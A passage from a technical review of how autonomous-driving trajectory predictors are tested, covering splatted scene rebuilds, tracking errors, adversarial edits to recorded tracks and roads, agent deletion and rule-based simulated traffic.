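Here α is an ellipsoid's opacity at that pixel. If the nearest ellipsoid has an opacity of 0.6 and the next 0.5, the first supplies 60% of the colour, the second 20%, and whatever lies behind them the remaining 20%. During training, the software compares its images with the recorded ones and adjusts the numbers to make them as similar as possible.

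Che and colleagues represent each moving vehicle with its own set of ellipsoids, which moves with the vehicle's tracked box. An error in the track therefore also puts the car in the wrong place in the image, even if the car looks realistic.

### A street in Munich

*Cam2Sim* tests whether a driving model behaves the same way on splatted images as it does on the road. The researchers drove a modified Volkswagen Passat along a 450 m residential street in Munich with three bends and parked cars. They rebuilt the street in CARLA, taking the road from OpenStreetMap and placing the parked cars by automatic detection with optional manual correction. They trained a splatting model on the recorded images to replace CARLA's camera view.

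They first checked the geometry by labelling each pixel of the real and simulated views as road, car or background at 3,144 points along the recorded drive. They then measured intersection over union (the area with a given label in both views, divided by the area with that label in either view). A perfect match scores 1. The average was 0.847 for road, 0.889 for background and 0.577 for cars. A simulated car with exactly the right outline would score about 0.58 if it were shifted sideways by 27% of its width, or roughly half a metre for a car seen from behind. The scores for cars varied widely between frames. The paper attributes the weaker match for cars to errors in locating them and to cars partly hiding one another.

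The splatted images were much closer to the recording than CARLA's. Their Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ statistically, was 37.7, compared with 245.9 for CARLA's.

The driving model, DAVE-2, turns camera images directly into steering commands, while a separate controller holds the speed at 20 km/h. It completed all three runs on the real street and all three on splatted images. It failed all three runs on plain CARLA images after 20 to 23% of the route, leaving the road twice and hitting a car once.

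The splatted runs differed from the real ones even when they finished the route. In the splatted runs, 67.3% of the sampled positions lay outside a driving corridor that the real runs never left, and these positions were an average of 0.49 m outside it. A deviation of that size can cause a collision on a street narrowed by parked cars. The steering was also smoother in the splatted runs, with an average jitter of 0.87 radians per second compared with 1.17 in the real runs.

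This is good evidence that image quality can determine whether a camera-based model stays on the road. It has little direct bearing on trajectory predictors, because DAVE-2 makes no forecasts and the researchers did not rebuild any moving traffic. The experiment also covers only one street, with three runs per condition. Every real run succeeded, so the experiment did not test whether the rebuilt street would reproduce a real failure.

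Plain simulated images can hide failures as well as cause them. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared a small-scale car's drives around indoor tracks with the same drives in a simulator. On one obstacle course, a camera-based model succeeded in all five real runs and failed all five simulated ones. In a second room with an unfamiliar background, it failed all three real runs and succeeded in all three simulated ones.

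### When the car leaves the recorded path

Splatting works best along the recording car's path. A single drive shows each object from only a few angles, and many arrangements of ellipsoids can reproduce those views while looking wrong from other angles. Away from the path, blobs float in the air and holes open in surfaces. Che and colleagues found that, on ten test scenes from the PandaSet driving dataset, the FID of ordinary splatting rose from 83 at 1 m to the side of the recorded path to 170 at 3 m and 232 at 5 m.

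Robustness tests often alter a scene to make the ego vehicle brake or swerve. The rendered images get worse when it does, so a failure may come from the rendering.

Che and colleagues' system, GenRe+, reduces the problem. It renders views 3 m to the side, cleans them up with an image generator, and then adjusts the ellipsoids to match the cleaned images. FID at 5 m drops to 114, and a scene takes under three minutes to rebuild. But the image generator fills hidden areas, such as the space behind a parked van, with plausible guesses, so the rebuilt scene isn't evidence of what was really there.

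They also tested whether perception software gives the same results on rendered images as on real ones. They rebuilt each scene using only the front camera, rendered the front-left camera's view, and ran the same object detector on the rendered and real images from that view. Recall, roughly the share of objects detected in the real images that were also detected in the rendered ones, was 0.38 with ordinary splatting and 0.61 with GenRe+. This is a hard test because the viewpoint is new, and agreement is probably better along the recorded path. Still, a tracker using these images would have gaps in many agents' tracks that would not occur on the road.

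### What perfect positions hide

Most simulator tests of predictors avoid such gaps by using oracle positions, the simulator's own record of where everything is. These positions are exact, are never assigned to the wrong agent, and can include agents that no sensor could see. If a pedestrian walks out from behind a van, for example, the predictor receives her whole approach. On the road, the tracker first detects her when she emerges and needs several frames to estimate her speed, so the predictor starts from a short, noisy track. The simulated forecast will therefore usually look better than the real one.

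The small-car experiment shows how many failures perfect input can hide. Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested a modular system that found obstacles with lidar and planned a path around them. On a course with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, the system failed four of eight real runs and none of eight simulated ones. When the team gave the planner exact obstacle positions, which came from motion-capture cameras in the real runs, it failed none of the eight runs in either setting. Perception errors had therefore caused the real failures, which did not appear in the simulator. When the real car drove with virtual objects blended into its real sensor data, it again failed four of eight runs. The obstacles stood still and the system had no predictor, but a predictor fed by the same lidar software would have received the same wrong positions.

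Tracking errors depend on how the agent is moving. *aUToTrack* (2019), which describes a tracker built for a self-driving competition, reports typical position errors of 0.21 to 0.35 m for a pedestrian. The typical velocity error was 0.18 m/s when the pedestrian walked straight across and 0.59 m/s when the pedestrian zigzagged, probably because the tracker's estimates lagged behind the motion. If a forecast carries these velocity errors forward unchanged for five seconds, its position will be off by 0.9 m in the first case and about 3 m in the second. Newer trackers may do better, but this pattern is a problem for predictors because their input is least accurate when the agent is hardest to predict.

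A predictor needs accurate positions on the road, which good detection in the image doesn't guarantee. *T2FPV* (2022) ran a camera-based detector and tracker on first-person views of pedestrian scenes. In one scene, the detector scored 96.5 out of 100 for finding people in the image but only 44.1 for locating them on a map viewed from above.

*RealTraj* (2024) distinguishes missed detections, position errors and identity switches, in which the tracker confuses two agents. If two pedestrians pass each other and the tracker swaps their labels, each track appears to make a sudden U-turn, and even a good predictor will forecast that both people walk back the way they came. Researchers can add such errors to clean tracks. *RealTraj* imitates missed detections by setting positions to zero, and position errors by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

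Artificial noise is easy to add to a rebuilt scene but may disrupt predictions less than real tracking errors do. If the noise changes independently at each step, a predictor can average much of it away. A lagging tracker shifts several positions in the same direction, which averaging cannot fix. Running a real tracker is therefore a more convincing test. *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes tests of three predictors with both synthetic noise and a real tracker. It concludes that careful tracking can improve forecasts considerably, while poor tracking can make them worse.

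Some newer predictors also take the tracker's uncertainty as input. Da Silva Martins et al. (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, give the predictor an uncertainty estimate for each observation so that it can rely less on uncertain ones. A simulator that supplies only exact positions cannot test this ability.

Human-checked tracks are not always better input for a predictor than a tracker's output. *Training Trajectory Predictors Without Ground-Truth Data* (2025) reports that annotated tracks contain unnatural oscillations and that predictors trained on smoother estimated tracks had lower errors. The test used only one small nuScenes subset and five KITTI sequences, but it suggests that a predictor's sensitivity to noise depends on the tracks it was trained on. Engineers should therefore know which kind of tracks those were before choosing the input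 for a test.

Scoring is also harder when the tracks come from real perception. Displacement error covers only the agents that the detector found, so a system that misses the difficult ones can get a better average. In *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection*, Peri, Luiten and colleagues (2022) built simple baselines that exploited weaknesses in the standard forecasting scores, and proposed new ones that count detection and forecasting together. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) still called for a benchmark that tests predictors under realistic conditions, including detection and tracking errors.

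### Forecasts from real and simulated lidar

Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023) make the most direct comparison of a predictor's output on real and rebuilt scenes in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*. They recorded twenty 20-second scenes on a California highway and rebuilt each one in simulation with the same map, vehicles and motion. They then ran the same detector, predictor and planner in open loop, once on the real lidar data and once on simulated lidar data from the rebuilt scene.

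For each agent, the paper measures the average distance between the most likely forecast from the real lidar and the closest forecast from the simulated lidar. It calls this minADE, but the number measures disagreement between two sets of forecasts rather than error, so a rebuilt scene would score zero if it made the predictor repeat the same bad forecast.

With a good basic simulator, the disagreement was 1.74 m. The comparison covered only enough detections to reach a recall of 0.3, because some versions of the simulator could not support a higher recall. It probably left out agents that were hard to detect, so the disagreement over all traffic may have been larger.

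The team then changed one feature of the simulator at a time. Freezing every vehicle for a full turn of the lidar, as many simulators do, had the largest effect. A spinning lidar takes about 100 ms to complete a turn, and a car at 30 m/s moves 3 m in that time. With the vehicles frozen, the disagreement rose to 2.70 m, and the share of real-lidar detections that reappeared in simulation fell from 0.80 to 0.55. Replacing vehicle models built from real scans with ones made by artists had a much smaller effect, raising the disagreement to 1.96 m.

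The team also used the real scans to correct the simulated ones, deleting simulated points that had no real counterpart and adjusting the distances of the rest. This cut the disagreement to 0.42 m. Simulator designers can use that figure as a target, but nobody can make the same correction in an altered scene because no real scan of it exists.

When the team used a mixture of artist-made and scanned vehicles, the forecasts disagreed more than with the basic simulator (1.93 m), but the plans disagreed slightly less. The researchers suggest the mixture may have improved the few vehicles that mattered to the planner, such as those directly ahead or behind.

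### Whole-vehicle realism scores

Waabi, the self-driving truck company where many of the *Towards Zero Domain Gap* researchers worked, has since applied the paired method in closed loop. Urtasun (2025), its chief executive, in *Simulator realism*, reports a score of 99.7% for the company's simulator. The same software drives a real scene and its copy, and the score compares the two paths:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

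Urtasun defines realism by how the vehicle drives rather than how the images look. She also argues for comparing matched pairs of simulated and real drives instead of overall statistics. For example, the simulated and real drives could contain the same number of hard brakes, even if false pedestrian detections caused the simulated ones and tyre debris caused the real ones.

The announcement doesn't state the number of tests or what the distance is relative to. If it were the distance driven, 99.7% over 500 m would allow an average gap of 1.5 m. The five examples shown are all lane changes or merges, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%. The score is also a poor measure of the predictor alone, because a wrong forecast for a car that the planner can ignore doesn't change the ego vehicle's path.

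Other companies do not publish similar measurements, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). In the same article, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, objects to using simulated data both to build and to validate simulators.

### Does photorealism matter?

Visual realism does not matter for a predictor that reads boxes and a map straight from the simulator, because the predictor never receives the images. Errors in the motion do reach it, so a plain scene with correct motion tests it better than a realistic-looking scene with wrong motion. This follows from how the predictor works and needs no experiment.

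The answer is less clear when perception software must first find the agents in simulated sensor data. Manivasagam and colleagues found that freezing the vehicles during a scan did several times more harm than using less accurate shapes, which suggests that motion matters more. But they tested lidar, not cameras, and the sizes of the two changes can't be compared on a common scale.

The small-car experiment suggests the opposite. Given the same commands, the simulated car travelled 30% too far, and its left turns were much too tight. But when both cars had exact obstacle positions, their paths differed by only 0.25 m, compared with 1.37 m when they relied on lidar. The steering and speed controllers apparently corrected most of the errors in the car's motion, but not those in perception. However, this result concerns the ego vehicle's motion, whereas a predictor depends mainly on the motion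 of other agents, which the ego vehicle's controllers cannot correct.

Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their review that better image quality can leave driving behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change the result of a test near a braking threshold. To test a predictor properly, simulated sensor data must lead the tracker to make the same mistakes as it does on the road, and image scores such as FID do not measure that.

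None of these experiments measured a predictor's error against the agents' true paths both on the road and in a simulated copy. To settle the question, researchers would need four copies of each scene, one for each combination of plain or photorealistic images and correct or slightly wrong motion. They could then run the same tracker and predictor on all four and see which copy's forecast errors were closest to those on the road.

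## Experiments that alter recorded trajectories and maps

If a predictor reads only tracks and a map, researchers can test it by editing those inputs directly. They take a recorded scene, change one thing within set limits, and measure how much the forecast worsens. These tests are open-loop. The same edits work on a recording or on a scene rebuilt in a simulator.

It is hard to know the correct prediction for an altered scene, because nobody drove it. If researchers bend a straight road to the left, the recorded driver's path leaves the road. If they make a car approach a junction faster, it may be unable to turn where it did in the recording. Each experiment therefore needs a score that still makes sense after the change, and limits on the change that keep the scene possible.

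### Bending the road

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, bent the roads in Argoverse, the predecessor of Argoverse 2. Its models receive two seconds of motion and forecast the next three. The team turned each scene so that the car faced along the x-axis, then moved every point (x, y) of the map to:

(x, y + f(x − b))

Here b is 5 m and f is zero for negative inputs, so the road changes only beyond 5 m ahead of the car. The shape of f is a single bend, two opposite bends or a ripple. For the ripple, f(x) = γ₁(1 − cos 2πγ₂x). With γ₁ = 6 m and γ₂ = 0.017 per metre, the road swings 12 m to one side and back every 59 m, and its tightest curve has a radius of about 15 m.

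A car can only take such a curve slowly. The highest possible speed on a curve of radius R is:

v = √(μgR)

Here μ is the friction coefficient between tyres and road, which the team set to 0.7, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the ripple above, the limit is about 10 m/s. If the recorded car was going faster than this, the team slowed its past motion to match the limit.

"Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Works, But Not Everywhere" tests predictors by adding bends to the road in recorded scenes. For each scene, it tries 60 bends and keeps the one that sends the largest share of the forecast off the road. It scores predictors by off-road rate, which doesn't depend on what the recorded driver did next. On the original scenes, forecasts from three leading predictors left the road in 1 to 2% of cases. On the bent roads, the rates were 63% for WIMP, 66% for LaneGCN and 82% for DATF. A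 simple rule-based model that follows the centre of the lane stayed on the road in practically every scene, so the bends were drivable.

These figures are the share of scenes in which at least one of the 60 bends caused a failure. The rate also depends heavily on how sharp the bends are. LaneGCN's predictions left the road in 8% of scenes with the gentlest bends, 35% at a third of full strength and 66% at full strength.

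Bahari and colleagues also searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for real roads that resembled their bent ones, and found places where LaneGCN's forecast left the road. They present these as examples and do not report a failure rate for real streets.

They suspect that the predictors had learned to rely on past motion. In most Argoverse scenes, a car's past track indicates where it will go, so a model can score well while making little use of the map. If the road bends only after the last observed position, the past track doesn't show the turn.

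### Shifting a car's past positions

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, altered the past motion of one car but not the map. They searched for the small shifts in its positions that would worsen the forecast most, and measured the error against the car's recorded future. No position could move by more than 1 m, which keeps a 1.7 m wide car inside a 3.7 m lane if it started in the middle. Speed, acceleration and jerk also had to stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's average.

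Across three predictors and three datasets, the search raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150% on average. On the urban dataset Apolloscape, ADE rose by 239% when each position could move up to 1 m, and still rose by 86% when the limit was 20 cm.

Trajectron++, a widely used model that takes in many features of each agent's motion, had the lowest error on unaltered tracks in all three datasets, but a simpler model called FQA did better on altered tracks in two of them. FQA relies mostly on the last two positions, so changes to earlier ones hardly affect it.

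In one scene, Zhang and colleagues made a car driving straight appear to be changing lanes. The forecast's average sideways error towards the ego vehicle's path grew from 0.18 to 1.27 m. Under the planning rules of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, the ego vehicle would have braked at 12 m/s² to let the other car in. The team also reproduced the attack on Apollo in a simulator.

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) soon criticized the limits in this experiment. In *AdvDO*, they noted that accelerations in the nuScenes dataset reach more than 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. Noise in the positions can produce such values, as the earlier example of a 10 cm tracking error showed, so limits taken from noisy recordings allow motion that no car could perform.

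Cao and colleagues instead altered the driving commands (acceleration and curvature) and calculated the positions from them. nuScenes records only two positions per second, too few to show how a car accelerated in between, so they also filled in the track between those positions. Their search raised prediction error by more than 50%, well below the rise of about 150% in the earlier experiment, although the two tests used different predictors and data.

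### A search confined to drivable motion

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on the same scenes. They used 1,024 left turns that people had driven in a simulator across the path of an oncoming self-driving car. The predictor, Trajectron++, received 1.2 seconds of motion and produced 100 forecasts of the next 1.2 seconds. ADE in this experiment is the average error over all 100 forecasts, not the error of the best one.

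The search first converts the turning car's positions into accelerations and curvatures, using the formulas given earlier. It then changes each value slightly, calculates the altered track, and gives that track to the predictor. Each acceleration may change by up to 2 m/s² and each curvature by up to 0.05 per metre. The resulting curvature may not exceed 0.2 per metre (a turning radius of 5 m), and the resulting acceleration must stay within the range found in the dataset.

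To find the worst changes, the team used projected gradient descent. Write δ for the full list of changes and L for a loss that falls as the forecast gets worse. Each round has two steps:

δ′ = δ − α∇L(δ)

δ_new = the permitted list of changes closest to δ′

The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the first step moves the opposite way, towards a worse forecast. The second step, the projection, brings the changes back within the limits. For example, if the first step raises a change in acceleration to 2.3 m/s², the projection cuts it to 2 m/s². The search runs for 100 rounds, with a step size α that starts at 0.01 and shrinks by 1% each round.

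The car must also stay close to its original track. The loss therefore includes a penalty:

−ln(0.9 − d)

Here d is the distance in metres between the altered and original positions. The penalty grows without limit as d approaches 0.9 m, which is the room a 1.7 m car has on each side in a 3.5 m lane. The "time-specific" version measures d from the car's original position at the same moment. A looser version measures it from the nearest point on the original path, so the car may reach that point earlier or later than it originally did.

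The main advance over earlier attacks is that the search also covers the car's future trajectory. Suppose an attack makes the car accelerate by an extra 1 m/s² during the last second before the forecast, so that it is 0.5 m further along and 1 m/s faster than in the recording. A forecast that correctly continues from there will be 1.7 m from the recorded position after 1.2 seconds, and its ADE against the recording will be about 1.15 m, although the predictor has made no mistake. In other cases, the altered car can no longer make the recorded turn, so a forecast that it will go straight is correct.

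Schumann and colleagues address this by also altering the future commands and requiring the car to stay within 0.9 m of its original path after the forecast begins. The car must therefore still make the same turn after the altered past. The table gives their results from searches for the largest ADE under the time-specific limit.

| What the search could alter | ADE | Largest shift in the past track | Average acceleration |
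|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | none | 0.5 m/s² |
| Past positions, freely within 0.9 m | 4.045 m | 0.77 m | 53 m/s² |
| Past positions, within limits from the dataset (the method of Zhang and colleagues) | 3.073 m | 0.71 m | 49 m/s² |
| Past driving commands | 1.030 m | 0.84 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Past and future driving commands, with the future held near the original path | 0.250 m | 0.15 m | 0.9 m/s² |

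Most of the apparent fragility came from physically impossible inputs. The altered tracks' average acceleration of 53 m/s² is more than five times that of gravity, and their average curvature implies a turning radius of less than 5 cm. With drivable commands, the error was about a quarter as large, and constraining the future cut the remaining error by three quarters. The worst forecasts weren't obviously dangerous, either. When the search altered positions freely, the share of forecasts that collided with the ego vehicle fell from 1.5% to 0.7%.

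The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method. The left-turn data include several collisions with extreme accelerations, which loosened the limits taken from the dataset. The data also have ten positions per second, and at that rate, moving a single position by 0.9 m along the road implies a false acceleration of 180 m/s². The same shift implies only 7 m/s² at two positions per second, the rate Zhang and colleagues used for two of their three datasets. Their original tracks may therefore have been less extreme than the table suggests, although the lower sampling rate also makes impossible motion harder to detect.

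Prediction remains somewhat fragile when the motion is drivable. The final search in the table more than doubled the error, and it did not find the worst case. A search set to maximize FDE instead, under the same limits, raised ADE to 0.581 m, five times its normal value.

How serious the extra error is depends on how far the input moved. In the eight searches that used driving commands to maximize ADE or FDE, the extra error was 0.9 to 1.2 times the largest shift in the past track. With freely altered positions, it was about five times the shift. A predictor that simply continued from the shifted position would produce an extra error about equal to the shift, so the results with driving commands are only weak evidence that Trajectron++ amplifies small changes.

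### A collision that the forecast misses

Another attack in the same experiment searches for a future trajectory in which the turning car hits the ego vehicle, and a past trajectory that leaves the forecast unchanged. Here the future trajectory may leave the original path, because the driver is meant to do something other than the harmless turn that the predictor expects.

The search put the turning car on a collision course in 72.3% of scenes. The largest shift in its past track averaged only 5 to 7 cm, depending on the version of the limits. The forecasts still matched the original turn, with an ADE of 0.105 to 0.123 m compared with 0.115 m for unaltered tracks. Only 1.8% of the forecasts included a collision. The team timed each forecast so that the ego vehicle could barely stop before the junction, which would leave little or no time to correct the mistake.

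Schumann and colleagues regard this as a critical weakness in the model, but it could equally be a limit that applies to any predictor. A shift of 5 to 7 cm is smaller than the typical position errors of the pedestrian tracker described earlier, so on the road the altered past might be indistinguishable from the original. A change of 2 m/s² in acceleration, the most the search allows, moves a car by up to 1.4 m in 1.2 seconds, which can turn a near miss into a crash. The two futures differ mainly in what the driver does after the forecast begins, which no track can show in advance. A better predictor could give the collision a higher probability but could not rule it out.

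### Deleting agents that should not matter

A third kind of experiment removes agents from the scene. This raises no concern about dynamic feasibility, since an emptier street is possible, but researchers must be sure that the remaining agents would have moved the same way without the removed ones.

For *Causal Agents* (2022), Roelofs, Sun and colleagues had five people watch each scene from Waymo's validation data and mark every agent that might have influenced the driving of the recording car. An agent counted as relevant if even one person marked it, but only 13% of agents were marked. The researchers then deleted all the others and had the predictors forecast the recording car's path again, expecting the forecasts to stay the same.

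The average error hardly changed. For MultiPath++, one of the predictors, minADE rose 5%, from 0.376 to 0.395 m. But the error fell in 43% of scenes, which offset much of the increase in the others. For example, if one scene's error rises by 15 cm and another's falls by 13 cm, the average rises by only 1 cm, even though both forecasts have changed noticeably.

Roelofs and colleagues therefore averaged the absolute change in each scene's error. The average was 0.141 m for MultiPath++, or 37.5% of the original error, and between 25 and 35% for the other models. The error changed by 10 cm or less in most scenes, but by more than a metre in a few and by as much as 8 m in some.

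The number of deleted agents explains part of the effect. Deleting all the irrelevant agents changed the error by an average of 0.131 m across the models, nearly as much as deleting the relevant ones (0.145 m). When the researchers deleted only as many irrelevant agents as there were relevant ones, the change was 0.051 m. Deleting more agents may have a larger effect because very empty scenes are rare in the training data. In some scenes, the forecast no longer followed the road layout once the other agents were gone, which suggests that the model had been using parked or distant cars to infer where the road was.

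The labels can leave out cars that matter to a forecast. In a queue of five cars, for example, the instructions asked people to mark only the one directly ahead of the recording car. A predictor could reasonably use the first car in the queue as an early sign of braking, so a forecast that changes when that car disappears is not necessarily wrong. This objection does not apply to forecasts that change when cars in a distant car park disappear.

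### Results on newer predictors

In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) ran a command-based attack with limits on the future trajectory against three more recent predictors. They used scenes from the RounD roundabout dataset and measured error as minADE over six forecasts. ADAPT's error rose by 34%, from 1.74 to 2.32 m, when positions could move by up to a metre. AutoBot's error rose from 1.65 to 14.5 m, and Wayformer's increased more than sixfold. Wayformer had been among the most accurate models in the team's other tests.

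A search for the worst case should raise a predictor's error more when positions can move farther and when the search targets that predictor. ADAPT's results follow this pattern, but those of AutoBot and FJMP do not. AutoBot's error was suspiciously uniform, staying almost exactly the same whether positions could move by 0.25 m or by 1 m, and whether the search had targeted AutoBot or another model. The error of FJMP, a fourth predictor, which the team could not attack directly, rose from 2.0 to about 12.6 m on tracks designed to mislead other models.

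Something that all the altered tracks share probably causes the huge errors. Schumann and colleagues note that the attack also smooths each track to keep its curvature and acceleration reasonable, and suggest that this may be why ADAPT's error sometimes fell. The smoothing, or another side effect of the processing, might also increase the other models' errors. The comparison doesn't include a run with the smoothing but no attack, which would help to settle this. Until there is one, the huge errors are better evidence of sensitivity to how engineers prepare the tracks than to worst-case driving.

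Newer attacks also need less access to the predictor. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that requires only knowing whether a given track makes the forecast fail. The search starts from an altered track that causes a failure and moves it step by step towards the original, reducing the change and keeping only the steps after which the forecast still fails. On two older predictors, Trajectron++ and GRIP++, the attack made cars appear to be starting a different manoeuvre in 41 to 81% of cases, with shifts below 0.45 m. In a separate test, it multiplied prediction error by 1.9 to 4.2.

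The search sets no explicit limits on acceleration or curvature. Li and colleagues argue that staying close to the original track keeps the motion realistic. The left-turn experiment is a strong reason to doubt this, since shifts of less than a metre produced accelerations of about 50 m/s². The risk of such accelerations is smaller with widely spaced positions, but only checking the resulting commands can rule it out.

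In recent tests, accuracy on clean data is still a poor guide to robustness. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), three kinds of model trained on real intersection data all had very low errors on unaltered input but differed in their sensitivity to changes in it.

### From worst cases to ordinary traffic

A common objection to these experiments is that a worst case found by gradient search is weak evidence about ordinary traffic. The search tries many combinations of small changes and keeps the most harmful one, which a real driver may never produce by chance. Zhang and colleagues found that their altered cars changed acceleration unusually often. A simple detector based on that pattern flagged 88% of the altered tracks but also 27% of normal ones, so the pattern also occurs without an attack.

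Harmful changes are not hard to find. In the same experiments, particle swarm optimization, which tries many candidates without using gradients, increased prediction error about as much as the gradient search did. About 90% of the tracks designed to mislead one predictor also increased the error of another. The effect on the second predictor was usually smaller, at 16 to 65% of the error on the original target. The predictors therefore share some weaknesses, but part of each worst case is specific to one model.

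Other failures appear without any search for a worst case. Roelofs and colleagues delete agents by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the predictors' output. *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* tests deliberately severe versions of faults that its researchers had encountered when running predictors in a real vehicle. They removed the map, kept only the latest observation of the agent, as happens when the perception system detects it late, or turned the agent's last recorded heading by 90 degrees.

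| minADE on Waymo data | Original | No map | Late detection | Heading wrong by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionCNN | 1.39 m | 2.93 m | 3.96 m | 18.74 m |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 m | 2.30 m | 2.49 m | 20.70 m |
| Constant velocity | 8.83 m | unaffected | unaffected | unaffected |

The heading error is so damaging because the software rotates each scene until the agent faces forwards, so a wrong heading turns the whole scene sideways. The constant-velocity model uses the speed in each direction and ignores the heading. The failure therefore comes more from how the software prepares its input than from how well the model has learned traffic behaviour, but it would be just as serious on the road.

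The objection is right about frequency, because a worst-case search shows that a harmful input exists within the limits but doesn't measure how often drivers or trackers produce one. To estimate that frequency, researchers would have to draw changes at random from real driving and real tracking errors, and report the full range of results alongside the worst one. The objection is weaker against the experiments as a whole, because the deletions and vehicle faults cause large changes in the forecast without a worst-case search.

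### Training on altered scenes

Most of these teams also tried adding altered scenes to the training data. Bahari and colleagues retrained LaneGCN on a mix of original and bent roads. With the bends at full strength, its off-road rate fell from 66% to 46%, a 30% reduction, and the share of forecast points off the road fell by about 40%. Accuracy on the original scenes did not change. The test used the same three types of bend as the training, so the improvement may not carry over to other road shapes.

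Defending predictors against altered tracks usually makes them somewhat less accurate on normal ones. Zhang and colleagues added random changes to the training tracks and smoothed all tracks, which reduced the error under attack by 26% but raised the error on normal tracks by 11%. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained on the attacks and also varied the ordinary training data. They report a 46% improvement on altered tracks and a 3% loss on normal ones.

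Roelofs and colleagues randomly removed stationary agents from the training scenes. This made one version of MultiPath++ less sensitive to agent deletions and reduced its error on the original scenes from 0.900 to 0.819 m.

Training on vehicle faults had mixed results. After training with wrong headings, MultiPath++ had an error of 1.31 m on scenes with that fault, about the same as on normal scenes. Training with late detections cut MotionCNN's error from 3.96 to 1.75 m, but MultiPath++'s only from 2.49 to 2.40 m. *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* concludes that such training works only for faults engineers anticipate, and that they are unlikely to anticipate them all.

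## Experiments with simulated traffic and human drivers

Once a rebuilt scene departs from its recording, the simulator needs another way to determine how the other vehicles move. Researchers use scenario programs, rule-based driver models, models trained on recorded traffic, and people using a driving simulator.

| Source of motion | What the tester can set | Main weakness when testing a predictor |
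|---|---|---|
| Scenario program | Manoeuvres, speeds and trigger distances | Cars do only what the programmer imagined |
| Rule-based model | Preferred speeds and gaps | Little variety, and drivers who yield too readily |
| Learned model | Routes or goals, depending on the model | May share the predictor's errors |
| Human drivers | The situation, but not the response | Few drivers, and no real danger |

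### Scenes written as programs

*A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (Indaheng, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presents a platform that tests predictors in the CARLA simulator. It includes 25 programs written in Scenic, a language for describing traffic scenes. The programs are based on two traffic datasets and on US government statistics about the events that lead to crashes.

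Each program defines a family of scenes. In one program, the ego vehicle turns right at a three-way junction while another car crosses in front of it. The program fixes these manoeuvres but gives ranges for the details, such as 7 to 10 m/s for the cars' speeds and 10 to 20 m for the distance at which the ego vehicle brakes for another object. The software picks a value from each range to produce a specific scene.

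It then searches the ranges for scenes in which the predictor fails, a process called falsification. After each run, it subtracts the forecast errors from the largest errors the tester will accept:

ρ = (0.1 − minADE, 1.0 − minFDE)

Both limits are in metres, and a negative value in ρ counts as a failure. If minADE is 0.15 m and minFDE is 0.6 m, ρ is (−0.05, 0.4), so the predictor has failed on its average error. The search uses these results to choose the next scene. It favours values that have led to large errors but also tries others, so that it doesn't keep finding the same failure.

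The researchers tested LaneGCN, one of the predictors that later performed poorly on artificially bent roads. It received two seconds of motion and forecast the next 1.5 seconds. The researchers ran 120 scenes from each of five programs. LaneGCN failed in 2.5% and 3.4% of scenes from the two programs in which the other car drove straight across a junction, and in 24% of scenes from the program in which the other car overtook the ego vehicle. It failed in 36% and 51% of scenes from the two programs in which the other car turned left.

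The 10 cm limit on average error is very strict. In the overtaking scenes, the final error exceeded a metre in only 3.4% of cases, so most of the failures there were small. In the hardest program, it exceeded a metre in 49% of cases, just below that program's failure rate. These rates are not estimates of how often LaneGCN would fail in traffic, because the search was designed to find failures.

The other cars also didn't behave like human drivers. In four of the five programs, the other car follows a set path at a set target speed and never reacts to the ego vehicle. LaneGCN was trained on real driving, so some of its errors on left turns may come from the way CARLA's cars turn. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still used. For example, the 2026 software that converts police reports into simulated crashes writes its scenes in an extended version of Scenic.

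### Rules for following and changing lanes

Rule-based traffic needs no script for each scene. Its best-known formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets a car's acceleration a from its speed v and the gap s to the car ahead:

a = A [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + v Δv / (2√(AB))

Here v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, s* is the gap the driver wants, and Δv is how fast the car is closing on the one ahead. The remaining constants are the minimum gap s₀, the preferred time gap T, the maximum acceleration A and the comfortable braking rate B.

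Suppose A is 1 m/s², v₀ is 15 m/s, s₀ is 2 m and T is 1.5 s. The target gap for a car travelling at 10 m/s behind another at the same speed is then 17 m. If a third car cuts in 8 m ahead, also at 10 m/s, the formula makes the following car brake at once at 3.7 m/s². Many people would slow down more gently, since the gap isn't shrinking. A second rule, MOBIL, determines when a car changes lanes and is designed to minimize the braking that the change causes.

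Rule-based traffic needs no large dataset, and its rules are easy to inspect. However, Ransiek, Reis and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Entities for Behavior-Realistic Driving Simulation*, note that rule-based cars usually keep to fixed routes and yield too readily, often stopping to avoid a collision. Replayed cars have the opposite fault, because they never give way. A predictor that always predicts that others will yield could therefore do well in rule-based traffic but badly on real roads.

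### Searching a learned model for near-crashes

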